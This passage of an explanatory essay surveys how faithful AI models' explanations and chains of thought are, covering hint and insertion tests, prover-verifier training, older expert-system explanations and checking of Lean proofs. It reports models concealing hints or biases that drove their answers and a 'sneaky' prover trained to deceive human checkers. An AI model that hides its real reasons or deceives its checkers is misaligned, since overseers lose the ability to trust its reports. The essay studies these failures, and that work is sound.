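The second example describes an older man sweeping the ground while somebody enters a building. Asked whether the man is outdoors, the model gave a 99.8% probability that the text didn't settle the matter. The researchers then changed "the building" to "the greyish building", and the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That sounds reasonable, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the colour of the building had made the difference.

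In their 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues identified a serious flaw in the test. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole question as its explanation. The copy always contains the inserted word, so it never leaves out a word that mattered. But because it also contains all the words that didn't matter, the reader can't tell which ones did.

Suppose researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and 10 of them change the answer. Three imaginary models explain themselves in different styles:

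| Style of explanation | Mentions of the 10 words that mattered | Mentions of the 90 that didn't | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole question | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0 |
| Long | 10 | 45 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Short and selective | 8 | 9 | 80% | 0.56 |

The original score looks only at the first column of mentions. The corrected score is the correlation between whether a word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. For the short style, 8 words mattered and got a mention, 81 did neither, 2 mattered but got no mention, and 9 got a needless mention. The correlation is (8 × 81 − 2 × 9) / √(10 × 90 × 17 × 83), or about 0.56. The four numbers under the root are the totals for words that mattered, words that didn't, words mentioned and words left out. (For the copied question this formula divides zero by zero, because nothing is ever left out. The table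 counts it as 0, since the mentions carry no information.)

The 2024 version also measures how much each word mattered. The original test counts a word that moves an option from 49% to 51%, because the top answer changes, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues instead add up the sizes of the changes in every option's probability and halve the total. For "exultantly", the probability of "neither" fell by 97.2 points and that of "contradicts" rose by the same amount, so the impact was 0.97 out of a possible 1. The score is the correlation between a word's impact and whether the explanation mentions it.

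The correction changed the results for real models. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers afterwards, it left out a word that had changed its answer 24.1% of the time on common-sense questions and 29.3% of the time on sentence pairs like those above. By the original test, the common-sense explanations were more faithful. But on the corrected test, their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs, because they tended to repeat large parts of the question and so mentioned nearly everything. On the sentence pairs, the model also scored higher when it explained itself after answering (0.41) than before (0.30), so explanations given first aren't always more faithful.

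In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found a weakness in their own correction. The correlation depends on how many of the inserted words matter, which is a feature of the test rather than of the explanations. If 50 of the 100 words in the table had mattered, and each style had still mentioned the same share of the words that mattered and of those that didn't, the long style would have scored 0.58 and the short one 0.70. They therefore proposed asking each model for explanations of several lengths, plotting how often each length mentions words that mattered against how often it mentions words that didn't, and taking the area under the resulting curve. A score of 0.5 means no information and 1 is perfect. If the long and short rows came from one model, it would score 0.90.

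Larger models were more faithful by this measure than smaller ones from the same family. That is encouraging, but the test used common-sense questions, such as whether a man is outdoors, and an accurate model has no reason for its answer that would look bad if stated. The test also inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, and gives no credit when an explanation uses a synonym for the inserted word.

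### Planting a hint

A hint is a better stand-in for the influences that users worry about. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing anywhere in its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large recent version of the test on 12 reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering:

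1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought credits the hint.

The best-known result comes from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young reports that when a hint in the prompt influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not evidence that the model had given its actual reasons.

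Young's models did better. From 498 questions and six kinds of hint, Young collected 10,276 switched answers, and the reasoning credited the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to the size of the model. The kind of hint mattered too:

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers whose reasoning credited it |
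|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, swayed too few answers to compare. The models' reasoning was most likely to leave out hints that pressed them to agree with an expert or with an earlier answer. Users are also most likely to give these hints by accident, since people often mention what they have heard or refer to an earlier conversation.

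These percentages depend partly on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of crediting a hint. The choice of judge also mattered. When Young rescored the same 10,276 answers with a keyword search, using a panel of AI judges only for unclear cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Nearly all the chains of thought for that hint mentioned the professor, but in many of them the main judge found no sign that the answer depended on the professor's opinion.

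Using only a keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, though final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer, or a summary of the reasoning, would usually not see the hint mentioned.

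Hint tests can have the same flaw as the insertion test, because a model that attributed every answer to a hint would score 100%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for such false alarms and still found that reasoning models mention influential hints much more often than other models do. Chance can also distort the results. If a model switches from its first answer at random on a four-option question, it will pick the hinted option a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

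### Cutting and changing the reasoning

Researchers use hints to test whether the reasoning leaves something out. They test whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all by altering the chain of thought. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and rewording it.

If researchers stop the chain of thought about John after "The pass mark is a C" and the model still answers "yes", it didn't need the sentence about his grade. If they change the D to an A and the model still answers "yes", it is ignoring the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that cutting the reasoning short shows whether the model needs it, while adding an error shows whether wrong reasoning affects what follows. Lanham and colleagues found that the effects varied a great deal between tasks, so a result on one task can't describe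 a model in general.

Researchers can edit a separate explanation in the same way. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test in which the model first answers a question given its own explanation. The model then edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer, and answers again in a new session given the edited version. The explanation passes if the model switches to the answer that the edited version supports.

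A model might never have written the edited version of its reasoning, so its response to the edit may not reveal much about normal use. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by leaving the reasoning unedited. They stop the model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and count how often it reaches its original answer. If the count jumps after a step, that step made the answer more likely.

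In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in almost the same words. The first of these steps had no effect. The second led it to find a wrong sign in the position of a point, and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Such steps were rare. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues also had other language models pick out the important steps from the text, and even the best one scored far below the best score the data allowed. They didn't test people, but readers should probably be cautious about judging which steps in a chain of thought mattered.

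In a hint test run the same way, the model judged whether the person who wrote a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that affected the verdict. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. A chain of thought could therefore mention the hint and weigh both sides at length without affecting the verdict.

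A step with no measurable effect may still be a necessary part of the argument. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a model always evaluates correctly. Writing down an intermediate result doesn't change the model's chance of success, because it would have reached the right answer anyway, but a different intermediate result might have led to a wrong answer. The method finds the steps at which the outcome was in doubt, but a user who wants to check the argument needs every premise.

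### Predicting the next answer

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, the reader should expect a different answer for a similar but younger patient.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other language models each saw both questions and the tested model's answer to the first, then predicted its answer to the second, once with the tested model's explanation and once without it.

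The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations helped for every model but left most of the possible improvement unachieved.

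Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A reader who relied on this neutral-sounding principle would have missed the influence of gender.

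People seem to benefit from explanations too, though this is a fairly new result. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which people found explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people predict how a "robot" (actually GPT-4) would answer a follow-up question, and found that they did better with its explanation than without.

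Hong and Roth also compared the two kinds of explanation, using AI judges as predictors, and their results differed between studies. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, a chain of thought helped the judges no more than a rationale written afterwards. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used questions about a passage of text, a chain of thought raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while a rationale raised it by only 3 to 4.

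The passage study also suggests that an explanation can improve predictions a good deal while revealing little about the model that wrote it. The researchers showed the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. For example, one chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which would help anyone predict that a competent reader would find no answer to a question about the latter.

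Researchers still disagree about whether models know anything special about themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They take this as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The studies used different models and tasks, so both findings could be correct.

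Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. One real prompt contained a short function called randomNum, with the inputs "max" and "min". Gemma 3 gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11, and the model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30, so the original names were evidently causing most of the mistakes. A programmer who knew this could watch for the same mistake in other code, which a correct account of the arithmetic alone wouldn't help them do.

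### Whether a justification has to be faithful

Even if a model's stated reasons often differ from its real ones, on one view users don't need the real ones. An argument with true premises and a valid inference supports its conclusion however anybody came to think of it. Mathematicians, for example, don't ask to see the failed attempts behind a proof. Webber and Joshi similarly accepted that a database system's justification need not match the way the system found its answer, and the designers of reconstructive explanation built programs on that idea.

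Nothing left out of a valid proof can make it invalid, but most justifications are weaker than proofs, and omitted facts can undermine them. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because the applicant has a low income and missed a payment last year. Both reasons may be true and relevant, but the applicant may also have a guarantor and ten years of perfect payments before that. If the model based the refusal on the applicant's postcode and then selected facts to support it, the selection would favour leaving out the guarantor and the good payment record. A reader could check every stated reason and still not know that the selection was one-sided. An unfaithful justification like this needs an independent search for contrary evidence before it deserves the same confidence as a proof.

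The opposing view is that users need the real reasons because they are often judging the system as well as the answer. Sheh and Monteath call unfaithful accounts "post-hoc rationalisation". They say it is vital to know whether an explanation is faithful when using it to correct faults, predict behaviour in critical systems or establish accountability. They don't think a service robot needs to give its real reasons to a puzzled passer-by, and suggest that an account the person will understand may be better. That seems acceptable when the robot is explaining a detour around a building, provided that nobody later uses the account to investigate a collision.

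| What the user wants to do | Does the user need the real reasons? |
|---|---|
| Check a proof, a calculation or a grade | No. The user can check the premises and inferences directly. |
| Learn about the subject | No, provided the account is sound. |
| Predict where the system will go wrong | Yes. Gemma's mistake depended on the names of the inputs, not on the arithmetic. |
| Repair a fault | Yes. Otherwise the programmer may fix something that had no effect. |
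| Detect bias | Yes. A biased system can give an acceptable reason for every decision. |
| Contest a decision | Usually. Disproving a reason that played no part may only lead the system to produce another. |

It is especially important for a model to give its actual reasons when bias is a concern. Siegel and colleagues cite a test of eight leading models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which found influences that the models' explanations didn't mention, including gender, race and less obvious ones such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. But unfaithful explanations don't always hide prejudice. When Mayne and colleagues studied income predictions, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the two people being compared differed in education, and no more likely if they differed in sex, race or age. The models seemed mainly to have trouble describing how they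 used the most relevant facts.

Faithful reasons also aren't a sign that the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across models and sets of questions. A model can faithfully report a bad reason, such as "I chose B because the professor did". Someone who only wants to know whether B is correct would do better to check the argument for B than to ask how the model arrived at it.

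### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers can also train models to give better reasons, and the two views lead to different kinds of training. If sound arguments are enough, the aim is reasoning that a reader can check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems, using a large model as the "prover" and a much smaller one as the "verifier":

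1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. In its helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In its "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from accepting solutions for their style alone. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones, so the training also made the prover better at deceiving them.

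The prover's solutions were easier to check, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to get the right answer. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm accepting a wrong answer would do. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and it rewards solutions for being easy to check, whether or not they match the process that produced the answer.

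Later work has aimed at faithfulness instead. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if another model can use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, the original question contains a hint and the changed question omits it. The reasoning has to make clear when the hint altered the answer, and must not attribute the answer to the hint when it didn't. When a chain of thought fails, the model rewrites it to state the influence openly and then trains on the new version, which was five times as efficient as waiting for good examples to appear.

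Hase and Potts score the result using two rates, the share of influenced answers that the second model identifies and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. The score is the square root of their product, so rates of 90% and 80% give a score of about 85%. A model whose reasoning always attributed its answer to the hint would score zero, because the second rate would be zero, so this measure doesn't reward the equivalent of copying out the question.

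Training raised the score by about 35 points for the model gpt-oss-120b. The improvement didn't carry over to hints against an option, and on general questions without a planted hint, predictions improved by only 2 points. A model that has learned to report one kind of influence may still leave out most others. The training also doesn't make the model less likely to follow the professor, since it rewards only an accurate report of having done so.

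Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of influences, taken mostly from real conversations. The models learned to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their behaviour, and this training also helped with planted hints that it hadn't included. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *CRoS* reports that a reward based on scrambled chains of thought improved accuracy as well as faithfulness.

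For some questions, developers can recover a real trace by having the language model do less. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Qing Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates the question into a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it. To answer whether John failed physics, the model would write a database query, and the answer would come from the query and the stored grade. The user can then inspect both, as with the older systems. The model may still translate the question wrongly, for example by looking up a different John, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be turned into code.

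## Shortening a justification so that it can still be checked

A stored grade or a database query is short enough to inspect easily, but many traces are much longer. Nuamah and Bundy (2020), in *Explainable Inference in the FRANK Query Answering System*, report that their question-answering program, FRANK, can produce a trace of several hundred lines. A user who stops reading partway through will miss any mistake that comes later.

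The safest way to shorten a justification is to remove whatever the conclusion doesn't depend on, as minimal witnesses and laconic justifications do. If the rest is still too long, the designer has to hide or rearrange things that the conclusion does depend on. There are four ways to do this, best tried in this order:

1. Leave out premises that the reader can supply.
2. Skip steps that add little.
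3. Reorganise the argument into a form that people find easy to follow.
4. Answer briefly, and expand on request.

All four can hide a mistake.

### Leaving out what the reader can supply

The conclusion that John failed physics rests on two premises, the pass mark and his grade. Webber and Joshi recommend stating the conclusion and only one premise, and letting the reader work out the other. They call this "modus brevis", the linguist Jerrold Sadock's term, which plays on modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The idea goes back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*.

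The system can therefore say either "Yes, he got below a C" or "Yes, everyone who got below a C failed". An administrator can work out the pass mark from the first reply and John's approximate grade from the second.

A short reply can draw attention to the premise it omits. Suppose the system answers, "Yes, he got a B." That supports the conclusion only if a B is a failing grade, so the administrator asks, "Is the failing grade really B or below?" She has understood the argument without accepting it, a distinction Webber and Joshi make. The program may have applied the wrong rule, or the department may really demand an A, but she knows which premise to question even though the system never stated it.

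She noticed the premise because it was surprising. A wrong premise that sounds normal is much harder to catch. Suppose a C passes John's undergraduate course, but the program applies the graduate rule, under which a C fails. It replies, "Yes, he got a C." An administrator who works mostly with graduate students may assume the same wrong rule and accept the answer. A newcomer who doesn't know the pass mark may conclude that a C must fail. A system should therefore omit a premise only if the reader knows the subject well enough to notice when that premise is wrong.

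The method also suits only short chains of reasoning. When one premise is missing, there is usually only one sensible way to fill the gap, but a longer gap can be filled in several ways. For example, if the system says that John lost his scholarship because he got a C in CIS531, one reader may assume that a C fails the course, that failing leaves John short of credits, and that the scholarship requires a full load. Another may assume that the scholarship requires a B average. Both explanations fit the reply, so a reader may check the wrong rule. Webber and Joshi therefore use modus brevis to shorten small parts of a long argument, not to replace the whole argument with a single clue. Here the system could say that the scholarship requires a full load and that John no longer has one because he failed CIS531 with a C, which leaves the reader to supply only the pass mark.

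*The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations* (Kass and Finin, 1988) divides the reader's work into understanding the words and inferring what the writer meant by them. Cutting words reduces the first kind of work but can increase the second, so the shortest explanation isn't always the easiest to follow.

Sometimes a reader needs help with a step the program treats as obvious. Davis (1980), in *Explanation*, gives an example from TEIRESIAS, a program that explained MYCIN's reasoning. A physician tells MYCIN that a sample came from the blood, and a later rule refers to the site as "normally sterile". If the physician asks how the program established this, TEIRESIAS cites the physician's answer to question 4 and lists the ten sites it counts as normally sterile. The list takes two lines, and it allows a physician who thinks one of the sites doesn't belong to object.

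### Skipping steps that add little

Some steps do little more than rename something, such as the MYCIN rule which concludes that a rod-shaped organism with a gram-positive stain belongs to the category "gram-positive rods". TEIRESIAS needed a measure of how much each step contributed in order to leave out such steps automatically.

Davis used the rule's certainty factor. The size of a step is −log(certainty factor), so a rule with a factor of 1.0 has size 0 and less certain rules have larger sizes. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which means that the sizes of the steps add up to the size of the whole chain. TEIRESIAS then scales the numbers so that the distance from the current question to the top of the goal tree is 10. For a chain of three rules, the calculation looks like this:

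| Step | Certainty factor | −log (natural) | Distance out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second rule | 0.8 | 0.223 | 6.8 |
| Third rule | 0.9 | 0.105 | 3.2 |
| Whole chain | 0.72 | 0.329 | 10 |

(The base of the logarithm makes no difference after scaling.)

If the physician types a number after WHY, TEIRESIAS covers that much of the distance in a single answer instead of moving up one rule, so WHY 7 would include the first two rules above. In Davis's example, MYCIN asks whether the laboratory found a significant number of organisms. Three rules connect this question to the choice of organisms that the treatment should cover, and together they make up about two-fifths of the distance to the top. WHY 4 therefore compresses all three into the reply that the program needs the number of organisms to decide what the treatment should cover. If that is too cryptic, the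 physician can type EXPLAIN to see the same stretch in full, or EXPLAIN 2 to see it in steps about half as big.

The middle rule in that example concludes with certainty 1.0 that the site of the culture is a place of infection if the disease is significant and the specimen is less than seven days old. By Davis's measure, this rule adds as little as the one about gram-positive rods. But the seven-day limit is a medical judgement that a physician might well dispute, and the reply to WHY 4 doesn't mention it. A rule can have a factor of 1.0 because it is true by definition or only because its author felt sure of it, and the measure treats both cases the same. A mistake in such a rule is also especially harmful, because the program passes on the rule's conclusion without reducing its certainty.

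Davis raised two other objections. Certainty factors aren't probabilities, so there is no formal reason to think their logarithms measure information. The measure also ignores what the user knows. Two rules with a factor of 0.8 count as equally informative, even if a physician uses one every day and has never heard of the other. Davis therefore saw the number mainly as a "dial" for getting more or less detail, whose exact settings didn't matter much.

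Wallis and Shortliffe report that people seldom used the numbered WHY, and they think this was because users had to choose a level of detail by hand. They would have preferred a program that could determine when a summary was appropriate.

### Adjusting for what the reader knows

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that takes account of the user's knowledge. Whoever enters a concept rates its complexity and its importance, and users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program then chooses which concepts to mention:

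- It always mentions the two ends of the chain.
- It mentions a concept in between if its complexity is at least the user's expertise and no more than two points above it. Simpler concepts would be obvious to the user, and more complex ones would be confusing.
- It also mentions any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise, however simple or complex it is.
- If the user asks for more detail, it raises the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

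Their example explains how overactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium, can lead to kidney stones:

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | Yes |
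| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Yes | Yes |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | Yes | Yes |
| Calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user with expertise 6 would find high blood calcium too simple to need mentioning, but the program includes it because of its importance.

For a novice, the program reduces eight concepts to three. The result is easy to follow, but it omits the least certain step in the chain, from calcium in the urine to calcium-based stones, which has a certainty factor of only .5. The step before it has a factor of .9, so by MYCIN's arithmetic, high blood calcium supports a conclusion of kidney stones with a strength of only .45. The novice reads that high blood calcium causes kidney stones, with no sign of this uncertainty. TEIRESIAS would have treated the omitted step as the largest.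 A program that chooses concepts by complexity could avoid the problem by printing the combined certainty of the steps it skips.

The prototype handles uncertainty better when it reasons from an effect back to a cause. High bilirubin (a pigment from broken-down red blood cells) in the fluid around a foetus suggests that the foetus's blood cells are breaking down. When a user asks why, the program describes the mechanism but adds that the conclusion is less certain than the mechanism, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. This caveat is worth keeping even in a short explanation, because the physician can check for either event.

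Asking users to rate their own expertise is a crude way to find out what they know. Kass and Finin argue that a program whose users differ in knowledge and goals needs a user model, a set of explicit assumptions about each person. Writing descriptions of typical users in advance is tedious and prone to error. Questioning people is slow, and they may be mistaken about what they know. Kass and Finin instead worked on inferring users' knowledge by "eavesdropping" on their conversations with the system.

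Sorting people into a few types had limited success in Lisp-Critic, a program that suggests improvements to Lisp code. An early version classified each programmer as a novice, intermediate or expert and printed an explanation written for that type. In *Explanations in Cooperative Problem Solving Systems*, Mastaglio and Reeves concluded that the program needed a more detailed model of each person, which it could update as the person learned.

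If a user model underestimates a reader's knowledge, the explanation includes things the reader already knows, which is annoying but easy to notice. Overestimating it is riskier because, as with Gilbert's "maximum presumption," the reader may not notice the gap in the explanation.

Kass and Finin also want to use the model to make justifications more convincing, by arguing from facts the user already believes. This is sensible if the system has several good arguments to choose from. But if the answer depends on a fact the user doubts, the system should state it, because the user most needs to question that fact.

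### Reorganising the argument

A computer's proof can be hard to follow even when every step is necessary. Webber and Joshi illustrate this with a puzzle by Robert Moore. Block A is on block B, and B is on block C. A is green, C is blue, and nobody knows the colour of B. Is there a green block on top of a block that isn't green?

The answer is yes. One way for a program to find it is resolution, a method that assumes the opposite of what it wants to prove and combines statements until two of them contradict each other. The proof that Webber and Joshi print has 12 lines, which amount to this:

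1. Suppose that no green block is on a block that isn't green. Then anything directly under a green block must also be green.
2. A is green and is on B, so B is green.
3. B is on C, so C is green.
4. But C is blue, and nothing is both blue and green. The supposition must therefore be false.

When Webber and Joshi asked people to justify the answer, most considered two cases. If B is green, then B is a green block on top of C, which isn't green. If B isn't green, then A is a green block on top of B. The colour of B therefore doesn't matter.

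This argument shows the reader which pair of blocks gives the "yes" in each case, whereas the resolution proof never identifies a pair. The proof also contains the line "Green B", which follows only from a supposition that later turns out to be false. Someone who read that line alone could easily think that B's colour was known.

Case analysis can produce very short justifications when a fact is missing. Suppose an administrator asks whether John failed, and the system doesn't know whether the department counts resits. If John got a D both times, the system can reply, "Yes, whether or not resits count, because he got a D both times." The administrator doesn't have to look up the policy on resits.

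But the form that suits one problem may not suit a slightly larger one. If there were ten blocks of unknown colour between A and C, a list of every combination of green and not green would have 1,024 cases. It would be better to start at the top of the tower and go down to the first block that isn't green. There must be one, because the bottom block is blue, and the block directly above the first non-green block must be green. This argument takes two sentences for a tower of any height, and it is more like the resolution proof than the two-case argument.

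Webber and Joshi hoped that a program could recognise a familiar strategy inside a machine's proof and rebuild the argument around it. The rebuilt argument would also need checking, because it differs from the machine's proof. In a case analysis, the obvious danger is a missed case.

A clear structure also doesn't make the premises true. Webber and Joshi retell a joke about a student who argues that there's no reason to fear a war. Either war will break out or it won't, and if it does, either the army will take you or it won't. The student continues in this way through being wounded and dying, saying at each stage that one of the possibilities is nothing to worry about. The argument is easy to follow, which at least helps a reader find the absurd claims.

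### Answering briefly and expanding on request

The methods so far require the system to decide in advance what to leave out. The system can also start with a short answer and let the user ask for the rest. Mastaglio and Reeves noticed that the sales staff in a large hardware store worked this way. The store carried more than 350,000 items, so a complete explanation of how one item related to the others would have been extremely long. The staff explained as little as possible and then followed up on anything the customer found unclear.

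Mastaglio and Reeves contrast this with the "man page", the standard manual entry for a computer command, which tries to include everything anybody might want to know. They argue that such explanations fail because they contain too much. Short-term memory is limited, so extra words make readers more likely to forget an essential fact before they reach the end.

They redesigned Lisp-Critic to offer information in four layers:

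1. The name of the rule behind the suggestion.
2. The programmer's code next to the suggested version.
3. A short description of the idea behind the change.
4. The relevant place in the computer's online manual, which ran to more than 4,000 pages in print.

The programmer only has to decide whether to accept or reject the suggestion. In many situations the first two layers were enough, although Mastaglio and Reeves hardly consider them explanations. The comparison of the two versions is an especially good justification because the programmer can check it without trusting a description.

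FRANK lets users control how much reasoning they see around any step. Steps above the chosen one show why FRANK needed its result, and steps below show how FRANK got it. By default, the explanation covers one level in each direction. For example, when asked which African country had the smallest population in 2010, FRANK replies that it found the countries in Africa, calculated the minimum of their populations, and arrived at Seychelles.

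The reply is brief and easy to follow, but the most likely mistake is in the list of countries, one level further down. If the data had omitted a smaller country, the reply would have read the same apart from the name. The user would need a reason to open the list, and Gilbert found that people rarely ask computers for explanations. A short answer should therefore include something that would reveal a common mistake. FRANK could give the number of countries it compared, so that a user who knows roughly how many Africa has would notice if several were missing.

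### A proof that nobody can read

Skipping and reorganising parts of Levent Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released as 175,187 files of Lean code with no paper, could not have made it readable in the week it appeared. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected value.

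Mathematicians could accept the result anyway because it had a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines this as a proof that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this check by hand, but it has so many steps that they generally leave it to a computer. The computer rejects the proof if any line doesn't follow from what came before, so a reader doesn't need to check the inferences in its 17 million lines.

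The reader still has to examine four things that the computer takes for granted or that could make its approval worthless:

| What to examine | What could go wrong | What people established about the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | The code proves something other than the theorem that the reader has in mind | Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library |
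| The definitions | A word in the statement has the wrong meaning | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version |
| The axioms | The code assumes something that it should have proved | The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker | A fault in the software lets a false proof through | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

Errors in the statement can be very small. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it. If a misstatement happened to be true, though,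 Lean could accept a valid proof of it.

"Checked in Lean" can also mean less than a reader assumes. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 whose code didn't even state the main theorem of the paper. One paper was about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more than it did.

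Definitions can take much longer to check than the statement that uses them. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Mathlib already contained the definitions it needed.

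The people who checked the Riemann proof took particular care over the checker because Lean had recently had a fault of this kind. Rubinstein ran a second, independently written program on all 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on, and it found no errors. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the other checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers also ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

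Most readers can't repeat these checks. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So most people's justification for believing the Riemann hypothesis is a short statement they can read, together with reports from people who ran the checks. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code and got the same result, so a reader doesn't have to rely on any one of them.

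Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude on the later version, which has about 76,000 lines. They also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, so even here they didn't recommend the shortest version for reading. The theorem statements are identical to those in Alpöge's code, so someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has as much to examine as before. The shorter code mainly helps people who want to study the argument.

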